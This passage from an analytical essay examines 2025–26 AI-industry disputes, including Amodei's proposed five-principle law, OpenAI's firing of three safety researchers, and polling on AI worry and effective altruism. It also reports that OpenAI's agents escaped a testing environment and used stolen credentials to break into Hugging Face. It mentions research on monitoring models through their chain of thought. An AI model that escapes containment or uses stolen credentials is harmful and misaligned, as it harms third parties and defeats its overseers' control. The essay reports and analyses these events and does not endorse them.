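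People who wanted regulation were suspicious as well. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition. It was about to sell shares to the public, boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion and had just had two consecutive profitable quarters. Karpf did not think the head of such a company should decide how fast the industry moved. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to say that no regulation was needed, but he did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

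On 30 November Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law based on five principles:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's.
4. A "speed limit" would keep AI from taking over its own development. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.
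5. The government would help to control the pace of the most advanced work and could block dangerous training.

He also announced that Anthropic would start following parts of this plan voluntarily. It would wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve future ones, and it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. This suggests that investors did not expect the plan to ruin the company, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

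Sacks again called it regulatory capture, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic, but this did not help much. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that "perhaps they just want regulation to cement their market position". The conservative magazine National Review was also unenthusiastic. Its article *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) stressed that Amodei wanted the government to impose "his own proposed regulations" on all his competitors. Five weeks earlier, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) had reported that AI leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability".

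The mathematician Olle Häggström, who thinks the race to build superhuman AI should stop altogether, made the opposite complaint, that Anthropic offered too little restraint. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that a 14-day wait was so inadequate that it left him almost speechless. He and Sacks, who thought Anthropic wanted too much regulation, could both point to the gap between what Anthropic wanted the law to require and what it would do on its own.

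Amodei has a reasonable explanation for the gap. If one company waits three months and its rivals don't, it loses its lead and the world is no safer. A sincere company in a race would therefore ask for a law that applied to everyone. A company that wanted to restrict its rivals would ask for the same law, so the request alone isn't enough to tell which kind of company is making it.

Almost any AI company that asks for a slowdown tends to look commercially motivated. The leader seems to be protecting its lead, while a company that is behind seems to want time to catch up, as Musk seemed to when he backed a pause in 2023. Because this suspicion applies to nearly every company, it is a poor way to tell good proposals from bad ones.

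It is better to judge a proposal on its content, by asking whom it would burden and who would escape it. The speed limit would probably hold Anthropic back more than most companies, because a company with one of the best models has the most to gain from using it to build the next. But if everyone had to wait, the leaders might also keep their places. Audits could favour large companies, since small ones would find them harder to afford, and Congress could deal with that by copying the revenue exemption in SB 53.

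Amodei's interests still matter where lawmakers have to take his word for something. His case for a speed limit depends on how much AI is already accelerating AI research, and the companies hold most of the evidence. Independent evaluators inside the companies could check that evidence, so lawmakers who distrust Amodei have more reason than most to support that part of his plan.

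## OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026

Independent evaluators inside an AI company need its employees to show them where to look and to explain what they find. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers raised the question of how freely employees may help evaluators in this way. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers say they were doing their jobs. The cause of the dismissals is not yet known because the documents that would show who is right are still private.

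### From the Hugging Face attack to the dismissals

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a testing environment. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get information for a task. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* later alleged that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI has said it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

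OpenAI asked the nonprofit evaluator METR to investigate. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had access for six days, which critics thought was too little (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published its findings in late August.

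Korbak and Balesni also studied whether people can still monitor advanced models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. On 1 September The Information reported concerns that OpenAI's new Astra model was harder to monitor in this way. On 12 September Altman promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. That month Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team, all posted on X about safety or the need to slow development of the most advanced models.

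On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The first version of the article named nobody, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026), but the newspaper soon named Korbak, Balesni and Wang, citing anonymous sources. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and OpenAI replied on X the next day.

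### The two accounts

OpenAI first said the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". A spokesperson later alleged a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). In an internal memo, one of OpenAI's research leaders praised the three researchers' work and wrote that the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". When TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken, OpenAI did not answer directly.

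Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI told him the reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, but did not put this in writing. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job.

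Balesni said OpenAI dismissed him for talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). He had been trying to get several AI companies to agree on limits that would keep their models monitorable, which would have been difficult without talking to outsiders. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Balesni had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

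OpenAI gave Wang a different reason for her firing, saying she had opened an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access to the account for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it. The department didn't, so the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. She said she opened a sensitive one by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

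Much of this is compatible with OpenAI's account. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, but he could still have told METR something he was not allowed to share. Balesni may have removed everything he considered sensitive and left in something his employer considered confidential, which is roughly what OpenAI said about Leopold Aschenbrenner when it fired him in 2024. Wang's case may be unrelated to the other two. OpenAI announced the dismissals together, which encouraged people to look for a single cause, but it may have had different reasons for each.

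The three researchers were more cautious in their joint letter than in their individual statements. Together they complained about unclear rules and a sudden change in what OpenAI tolerated, but they did not accuse the company of retaliating against them. Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. Wang called the circumstances "suspicious".

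### How headlines described the dismissals

On 1 October, journalists working from the same *Journal* report wrote very different headlines. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* followed the company's account and used its euphemism for firing, "parts ways", but attributed the claim of mishandling to OpenAI. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) took its headline from a post by Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. Casar hedged with "looks like", but he also called the firings outrageous and asked what OpenAI was hiding, when nobody outside the company knew what the three had shared.

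The next day Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had a neutral headline but a more suggestive summary, which said the firings "coincide with growing internal panic" about runaway AI. The timing is weak evidence that the two were connected, because OpenAI had some safety controversy almost every week that year.

After the letter appeared, some outlets led with the researchers' side, such as Engadget in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026). Others led with the company's side, such as CBS News in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* and the conservative site Hot Air in *OpenAI Says Three Fired Safety Researchers Got The Boot* (Welborn, 2026). Each headline accurately reported what one side had said.

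The Associated Press story that ABC News carried was less careful. Its headline presented the firings as part of a "dispute over AI risks", stating the safety reading as fact, although the article itself included OpenAI's denial. The article also attributed Balesni's accusation to all three researchers. The News International went further, writing that the three had "revealed" that OpenAI fired them for raising safety concerns, although Korbak and Wang had each reported being given another reason.

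Even so, most of these headlines were more careful than those about Altman's 2023 removal because they more often made clear who was making each claim.

### What came out later

In late October a further report complicated both accounts. OpenAI had reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

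Many people use disappearing messages as a routine privacy setting, though they can also suggest that someone has something to hide. An employer can reasonably worry about them, especially if regulators are investigating it and it may need to preserve its records. They also make the dispute harder to settle, because the deleted messages might have shown that the researchers shared nothing confidential.

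On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three researchers had shared and with whom, why this was a reason to fire them, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers to these and other questions by 13 November, and asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who shared safety information.

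The lawmakers cited a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. This is good evidence that commercial pressure affected safety work at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence about the dismissals, because the letter, as Constantin describes it, does not identify either employee as one of the three researchers who were fired.

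The word "whistleblower" also suggests legal protection that the researchers probably lack. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI knew of no law that covers disclosures to outside safety groups, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one. He added that this did not make the firings right, and he withheld judgment until more facts came out.

In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which the California Attorney General blamed partly on the company's internal culture. The case could reveal documents about how managers responded to safety warnings. But it is about the attack, so a court could decide it without finding out why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers.

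### Why the cause is undetermined

The four questions that helped with the older disputes are of little use here. OpenAI has consistently said that the three mishandled information, but it has not publicly identified the information or the rule. Employers often say little about dismissals, for privacy or legal reasons, so OpenAI's silence isn't an admission. But OpenAI also said on X that it had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", and the three can't answer that without knowing what they are accused of. They had heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, for example, but wrote that OpenAI had never raised it with them.

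No one has testified under oath about the firings, and OpenAI has not published its investigation. The most detailed document is a letter the researchers wrote a week after they lost their jobs, when they had their reputations to defend.

It is also hard to tell whether the dispute depended on different views about AI risk, because in public the two sides mostly agreed. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which were to bring outside auditors into the company, keep models monitorable and let safety staff talk openly with outside experts. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition for a slower pace of AI development. OpenAI evidently did not fire everyone who held such views, so the three researchers' opinions can't fully explain the firings. But people who agree about the dangers can still disagree about how much outsiders should know, and talking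 to outsiders was central to Korbak's and Balesni's work.

Each side benefits from its own explanation. In the week of the dismissals, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about its cybersecurity incidents and a federal investigation into its safety practices became public, so the company had good reason to deny punishing safety staff. The researchers would find a dismissal over safety much easier to explain to a future employer than one for misconduct.

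### Evidence that could settle it

OpenAI may have fired the researchers to enforce an ordinary confidentiality rule, used the rule as a pretext, or acted in good faith in a way that damaged safety work.

If the firings were ordinary enforcement, OpenAI should have a written policy that predates the conduct, messages or access logs that show a breach, and a record of punishing similar breaches outside the safety team. The company could have had a strong reason to be strict. According to Bloomberg, some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Such details could help an attacker if they spread beyond the intended recipients. Like Aschenbrenner, many people who worry about AI want companies to guard this kind of information more closely.

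If the breach was a pretext for firing the three researchers, internal messages might show that managers wanted them gone before anyone had found it, or that the investigation began because of their September posts. It would also suggest a pretext if colleagues had shared similar material with outsiders for purposes less awkward for OpenAI and kept their jobs.

The good-faith explanation fits the researchers' statement that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". Managers might sincerely have thought that Korbak had gone too far, while he believed he was following the rules as they then stood. The dates of each policy version, and any instructions or approvals he and Balesni received, would help show whether this was the case.

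Some of the evidence is outside OpenAI's control. METR and Greenblatt know what they received and could describe it in general terms without revealing secrets. Wang's account should be the easiest to check, because her request to the IT department and her message to the executive probably have timestamps. An independent reviewer could confirm or reject it in an afternoon. The reviewer might reach a different conclusion about her than about her colleagues.

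### The effect on staff and how to defend outside access

The three wrote that the dismissals and the rumours about them had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". These claims come from people who no longer worked at OpenAI, and the company says it does not fire people for raising concerns. Better evidence of this fear would be a confidential staff survey, a fall in the number of internal safety reports, or evaluators finding that employees had become slower to answer questions.

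Still, the fear they describe would be reasonable even if OpenAI had a good reason for every dismissal. If employees see the company fire METR's main contact over his communication with METR, and don't know what he did wrong, they will probably tell evaluators less. They may withhold information that OpenAI would have been happy to share.

An observer can therefore defend evaluators' access and employees' freedom to speak without claiming to know OpenAI's motive. The observer could ask OpenAI to publish rules on what staff may tell evaluators, give dismissed safety staff written reasons, and let an independent reviewer examine the evidence in private. These steps would do OpenAI little harm if it had only enforced its rules, and the review would have a good chance of exposing any retaliation.

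Some safety advocates may find arguing for clear rules too timid, since a company that had punished critics would welcome talk about procedure. An open accusation also attracts attention faster, as Casar's post did. But if documents later show a serious breach of security, the case for clear rules would still hold, while people who called the three researchers whistleblowers will find it harder to get others to listen when the next employee needs defending.

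OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would soon share details. Those contracts will matter more to evaluators than any statement about motives, particularly if they let employees answer evaluators' questions without fear of breaking a rule they have not seen.

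## What the cases share, and what is known of their effect on opinion

One of the six conflicts, the 2024 resignations from OpenAI, was mainly about safety. Two were mainly corporate, two were mixed, and the cause of OpenAI's October 2026 firings is still undetermined.

| Case | First interpretation | Later evidence | Finding | Who promoted each reading | Visible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
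| Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI (2020) | Cautious researchers left after OpenAI took Microsoft's money | Feuds over authority and credit, distrust of Altman, and a real disagreement about what an AI company is for | Mixed, provisionally | Safety: Anthropic and parts of the press. Power and credit: insiders who spoke to reporters | Anthropic attracted money, recruits and cautious customers |
| OpenAI's board removes Altman (2023) | Directors who feared AI tried to slow it down | The directors thought Altman had misled them about many things, including safety reviews | Mainly corporate | Safety: the board's critics and many of its defenders. Honesty: former directors and WilmerHale | A new board, a backlash against effective altruism, and a fresh argument for binding rules |
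| Safety researchers leave OpenAI (2024) | OpenAI put products ahead of safety | Leike's team got far less computing power than OpenAI had promised; some colleagues left for other reasons | Mainly about safety in Leike's case | Safety: Leike, Kokotajlo and others who left. OpenAI said it had a different approach to safety | OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms; senators wrote letters and a whistleblower bill |
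| Musk leaves OpenAI (2018) and sues it (2024) | OpenAI betrayed a safety-minded charity | Emails show a fight over control, and all the founders wanted a for-profit company | Mainly corporate; the motive for suing is less certain | Safety: Musk. Commercial: OpenAI | Sworn testimony about OpenAI, and subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits |
| Anthropic's disputes with the US government (2025–26) | A stand on safety, or a bid for regulatory capture | Both sides took the risks seriously but disagreed about who sets the limits | Mixed; the reason for the punishment is in dispute | Safety: Anthropic and much of the press. Commercial: Sacks and Pentagon officials | Conflicting court rulings, lost government work and a broad coalition of supporters |
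| OpenAI fires three safety researchers (2026) | Retaliation, or a breach of confidentiality | Little, apart from a report about disappearing messages | Undetermined | Safety: Balesni and Congressman Casar. Misconduct: OpenAI | A letter from 20 House Democrats and reports of fear among staff |

These six cases are more useful for working out how a wrong explanation comes to be accepted than for estimating how often journalists get such disputes wrong. They are a poor sample for that estimate because they are famous for having been fought over in public. The sample would leave out a researcher who resigned over safety without telling anyone, or a pay dispute that everyone described correctly.

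### Why the first explanation was often wrong

The people who knew the real reasons for a dispute often kept them private, and not always to deceive. OpenAI's directors were protecting Murati, Dario Amodei was polite about his old employer for years, and many researchers who left OpenAI had signed contracts that forbade criticism. In 2026 OpenAI fired three researchers without saying which rules they had broken. Outsiders had to guess, and they often relied on whoever spoke first. In November 2023 that was Brockman, who was not neutral.

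News coverage suggests that many readers were used to hearing about AI as a threat well before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, so they and journalists already had a familiar way to interpret the dismissal. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published by 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. After the launch, coverage grew tenfold, linked AI more closely with danger, and centred more on experts and political leaders. The last articles date from May 2023, six months before Altman's dismissal. The sample excludes paywalled papers such as the *New York Times*, and the study did not look at company disputes in particular.

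Outsiders also inferred participants' motives from their connections. Critics of OpenAI's board did this in 2023 by pointing to its ties to effective altruism, and Hegseth did the same with Anthropic in 2026. OpenAI did it too when it looked for links between Musk and its nonprofit critics.

People saw Altman's removal as a safety dispute for so long partly because that explanation suited both his allies and the directors' admirers. Musk and OpenAI, by contrast, wanted opposite explanations of their quarrel, and each paid lawyers to find documents that contradicted the other. As a result, the public learned far more about that quarrel than about Altman's removal.

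### Where the cases differ

Leike explained his resignation within days, under his own name and while he still had shares to lose. Anonymous colleagues then confirmed his main point, and the first interpretation has needed little correction since. The same story about safety and profit had misled people in 2023, but this time it came from someone with first-hand knowledge.

The confusion in the Pentagon dispute came from the broad meaning of "AI safety". More openness would not have fixed it there either, since Amodei and Hegseth both stated their positions publicly.

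Commercial motives turned out to be the better explanation of Musk's case, but OpenAI then took this as a reason to suspect the same motives in several nonprofits with similar complaints.

### How many people have heard of effective altruism

These disputes could have changed public opinion of safety advocates only if the public noticed them. The most relevant evidence comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that regularly studies attitudes to effective altruism. Its Pulse project surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. *Pulse 2024: Awareness and perceptions of effective altruism* describes an earlier wave of 4,890 adults, surveyed between July and September 2024.

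Measuring awareness of a small movement is hard because people say they recognise things they have never heard of. In both surveys about 12 percent picked effective altruism from a list of terms, but 8 percent picked "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. So they asked people who said they understood effective altruism to explain it in their own words. The answers suggested that 1 to 2 percent of adults really knew of the movement when judged generously, and 1 percent or less when judged strictly.

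OpenAI was much better known. In 2025, 62 percent of American adults said they had heard of it, up 7 points from the year before. Only 18 percent said they had heard of Sam Altman, more than a year after the famous boardroom fight that centred on him. That was slightly fewer than the 20 percent who had heard of Sam Bankman-Fried.

Among the few who knew effective altruism in 2025, 65 to 70 percent liked it and 20 to 28 percent did not. The 2024 results were less favourable among people who met the strict standard, with 51 percent positive and 38 percent negative, but only 39 people met it. The nine respondents who mentioned FTX when they explained effective altruism that year all disliked the movement, and they made up more than half of everyone who did. Because mentioning FTX was enough to meet the strict standard, the 39 probably included too many people who knew effective altruism mainly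 through the FTX fraud.

The researchers gave everyone else a short description of the movement. In 2025, 7 percent responded negatively and 57 percent positively, down from 64 percent in 2024. The drop was largest among Republicans, older people and those with less education.

None of these numbers measures trust in people who warn about AI. Someone can admire Leike without having heard of effective altruism, or like the idea of comparing charities but think fears about AI are absurd. The description mentioned AI only once, as an example of a long-term risk.

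The surveys can't show how Altman's removal affected effective altruism's reputation either, because the first wave began about eight months afterwards. The closest thing to a baseline is the same researchers' earlier polls, which found awareness of the movement similar to that in 2024. Neither FTX nor OpenAI seems to have made the movement widely known.

National averages could still hide a big change among a few influential people. The 2024 report suggests that awareness may exceed 10 percent at elite American universities, and that young people in Silicon Valley are probably much more likely than average to have heard of the movement. Many of the investors, engineers and congressional aides who matter to AI safety come from places like these, and a national survey of 5,000 adults reaches very few of them.

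### Worry about AI since 2023

The data on worry about AI itself start earlier. Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults on 14 April 2023, then asked about worry again that June and in both Pulse surveys. In *Pulse 2024: Attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, Elsey and Moss (2024) estimated how likely a randomly chosen adult in 2024 was to worry more than one in 2023, with 50 percent meaning no overall change. The estimate was 58 percent compared with April 2023 and 56 percent compared with June, a modest but reliable increase.

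Worry then almost stopped rising. In *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, Elsey and Moss (2025) compared worry in early 2025 with worry the previous summer, and the result was 51 percent. Most adults still worried "only a little bit" (37 percent) or "not at all" (19 percent).

Worry increased between June 2023 and summer 2024, a period that included both Altman's removal and the resignations of Leike and his colleagues. In the same period, millions of people started using chatbots and companies released much better models. In a comment under the 2024 report, Moss wrote that the surveys hadn't examined why worry was growing. He added that Rethink had originally wanted to run Pulse every month, partly to follow reactions to particular events, but its funding had changed. Monthly surveys through the autumn of 2023 might have shown whether Altman's removal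 affected worry.

The surveys are more informative about how the public divides on AI. Headlines in 2023 described two camps, doomers and boosters, and insiders often add a third that cares about bias and privacy and considers talk of extinction a distraction. Elsey and Moss asked about half of their 2025 respondents to rate statements of these views from −3 to +3. Concern about bias and privacy averaged 1.4, and the idea that AI poses a significant danger averaged 1.2. Speeding up AI averaged −0.3, so respondents were on average slightly against it. People who worried about one kind of harm tended to worry about the other, so very few members of the public seem to be choosing sides in the argument among insiders.

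### The polls of 2026

By 2026 Americans had become more negative about AI. In 2021, 37 percent told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about it, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, put the latest figure at 52 percent, with 9 percent more excited than concerned. He compared five surveys with different wordings and found that more people were negative than positive in all five. The size of the gap varied because many people choose a middle answer when one is offered.

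Distrust of AI companies and belief that AI is dangerous seem to go together. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 percent of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Eighty-six percent wanted the companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down.

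Many Americans apparently think that AI is dangerous and that the people building it are untrustworthy, and they want someone else to check the companies' work. For them, suspicion of Altman or Amodei may be a reason to support regulation, whereas people who see the disputes as commercial usually treat a bad motive as a reason to ignore a warning.

A Politico poll from the same month asked directly about motives. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that only 26 percent of respondents thought AI leaders were warning of existential risks as a marketing stunt. Landymore's conclusion that the public was mostly "buying what AI leaders are saying" is a bit too strong, since a person can doubt a warning without thinking it is a stunt. But about two thirds of respondents also saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, so sceptics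 like Sacks have not persuaded most people.

Anthropic's reputation for caution has not led most young Americans to trust its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The News International reported a CNBC survey in which more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust him to act responsibly with AI. Roughly 70 percent distrusted Altman and Zuckerberg. Some respondents may never have heard of Amodei and distrusted any AI executive, so the small difference between the three men means little. Still, if many young people had heard the story that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI on principle, Amodei should have done better than Altman.

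Strong opinions about AI also don't necessarily affect how people vote. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, blame the way advocates talk about extinction. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect such a warning to their own lives. If they are right, advocates would have struggled to mobilise the public even without the disputes at OpenAI.

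### Polls taken before and after a dispute

A few pollsters happened to ask the same questions before and after one of these disputes. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the most useful example because 1,241 of its respondents took part in both February–March and June–July 2026. Musk's trial, which included testimony about Altman's honesty, took place between the two surveys. The share of adults who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65 to 68 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

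In the same survey, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent, far more than chance would explain. The survey could therefore detect a large shift in opinion, and it showed none on regulation. The prospect of a local data centre seems to have changed more minds that spring than the trial did. However, the survey could have missed a shift of a few points on regulation, and it had no question about safety advocates or OpenAI.

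Quinnipiac also found little change between March and September 2026, when 53 percent of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Musk's trial and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents both happened between the two polls.

Opinion of AI improved in one poll taken just as news of OpenAI's firings came out. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), based on interviews from 1 to 5 October, reported that 46 percent of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45 percent unfavourably, compared with 42 and 51 percent a month earlier. The timing does not show that the firings caused the improvement, though many people would have blamed them for a decline.

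### Investors

Anthropic's growth suggests that the complaints about OpenAI's board did not mean investors found safety-minded companies too risky, since Anthropic should have suffered most if they had. It grew from a $124 million funding round in 2021 into a company whose founders are billionaires. Investors also bought its shares even though the offering documents it filed in October 2026 give public shareholders almost no control.

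Anthropic's investors may not have liked the arrangement. Investors tolerate a lot from a company that is growing this fast, and they might have treated a safety-minded company with poor sales very differently. Anthropic is also still run by one of its founders, so buying its shares means backing a founder, which is close to what Khosla recommended. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, had used their power to dismiss a founder.

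This fits the reactions of 2023, when investors mostly objected to how OpenAI was governed. The terms investors demanded from AI companies before and after November 2023 would be better evidence than valuations, which mostly reflect expected growth.

### Lawmakers

While Sacks and Hegseth attacked Anthropic, legislators mostly moved towards more regulation. The Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws, California enacted SB 53, and senators from both parties introduced the whistleblower bill. By December 2026, members of Congress had also proposed regulating the most advanced systems directly, but none of the proposals had become law.

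Hostility did the most damage where an official could act without a vote. Hegseth could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk without persuading Congress, whereas a legislator who dislikes safety advocates needs a majority to do them much harm.

Introducing a bill is easy, and few of these proposals have got far in Congress. The polls suggest an explanation unrelated to company disputes. Regulation is popular, but few voters choose a candidate because of it, and neither party has much of an advantage on the subject. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reported that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither to do a good job.

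The clearest link between any of the six cases and a bill is Senator Grassley's response to OpenAI's exit contracts. He could object to the contracts without deciding whether Leike was right about superintelligence.

### Other explanations for changes in opinion

FTX is the most obvious rival explanation for any damage to effective altruism. Bankman-Fried was convicted about two weeks before Altman's dismissal, so it would have been hard to separate the effects of the two events even with a good poll from that winter. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, which compiled several surveys from 2022 and 2023, found little effect on the general public. About 99 percent of people who knew of effective altruism did not mention FTX.

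The damage was much greater inside the movement. More than 30 percent of the members who answered a December 2022 survey had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures. A reader with access to the data reported, in a comment on the compilation, that satisfaction had fallen for 43 percent of 951 respondents and risen for 4 percent.

The same compilation mentions claims that FTX had especially alarmed people who work in policy, but one contributor suspected that effective altruists in policy overestimated how much outsiders cared. If the claims are true, some of the suspicion that safety advocates met in Washington after November 2023 began before then.

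Party loyalty explains some of the differences in opinion, but not the general direction. In the poll Labow described, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Annenberg found a similar gap in the summer of 2026, when 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Majorities of both parties agreed, even though a Republican administration was openly attacking one of the companies asking for regulation.

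Industry lobbying has probably affected lawmakers more than it has affected the public. A company that would have to comply with a law has reason to oppose it whatever happens at OpenAI. The legislative record alone can't show how much of the resistance to regulation came from lobbyists and how much from distrust of safety advocates.

Progress in AI, and the accidents that have come with it, may affect opinion more than all of these. The Politico poll came shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", and after Amodei called for a slowdown with support from Altman and Musk. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A frightened respondent could have been reacting to any of these events, or to a chatbot that had become good at the respondent's own job.

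### Whether a suspected motive weakens a warning

Polls are a poor way to find out whether people discount a warning because they suspect the speaker's motives, since those who distrust AI executives may also differ from everyone else in many ways. An experiment can avoid this problem by giving randomly assigned groups the same message from different speakers.

In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published a classic experiment on how a speaker's self-interest affects persuasion. Students read arguments about how much power the courts should have, attributed either to a prosecutor or to a convicted criminal. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, which would have benefited him, but he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones.

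The result fits Leike and Kokotajlo fairly well, because both put valuable shares at risk by speaking. It is harder to apply to Amodei, because people disagree about whether regulation would hurt Anthropic or protect it from competitors, whereas a criminal clearly has nothing to gain from stronger courts. Listeners who believe Sacks will see Amodei's request for regulation as self-serving, while others may see it as a sacrifice.

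The experiment also measured agreement with a single argument, whereas a warning about AI contains two claims, that the danger is real and that a particular remedy would help. A better test for this field would show people the same warning from an AI executive, a former employee who had given up shares, and a university researcher. Researchers would tell some readers that the executive's company was about to sell shares, then ask everyone separately about belief in the danger and support for outside audits. Learning about the share sale might well make people doubt the executive's warning and want the audits more.

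## What the cases suggest about credibility and alliances

Safety advocates had to decide how to behave in the next dispute without waiting for such an experiment. They began arguing about how to do so within days of Altman's dismissal, mostly on the EA Forum and LessWrong, a site where many AI safety researchers write.

### Whether the dismissal had helped

In *Dialogue on the Claim* (2023), two LessWrong users debated whether dismissing Altman had made an AI catastrophe less likely. At the time, he and most of his staff still seemed to be moving to Microsoft. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the dismissal had reduced the risk, because he expected Microsoft's bureaucracy to stifle the people who most wanted to build AI quickly, which would take the leading company out of the race. He thought the hostility towards effective altruists on Twitter hardly mattered by comparison,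 and that effective altruists noticed it mainly because it was about them.

The other user expected Microsoft to be a strong competitor with more money and less caution than OpenAI, and feared that the directors had used up credibility that other people would need later. Wentworth asked for a specific story of how this could matter. The user replied with a hypothetical in which researchers discover a safer but more expensive way to train AI. In this scenario, Leike is convinced but feels burned by the episode. Sutskever agrees too, but his colleagues resent the "doomers" who tried to fire Altman without saying why. Some officials in Washington avoid the researchers because of Toner's part in the affair. As a result, nobody pays for the safer method, even though nobody has refuted the discovery.

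Wentworth asked how much more likely the dismissal had made such an outcome, and the other user declined to guess. A note added 36 hours later reads, "Well that model sure got downweighted quickly." Altman was going back to OpenAI, which removed the benefit Wentworth had counted on but not any damage to credibility.

The two did agree that the directors should have published their reasons. On the EA Forum, some users called the directors unprofessional within two days, and others pointed out that nobody yet knew enough to say so.

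### Giving reasons early

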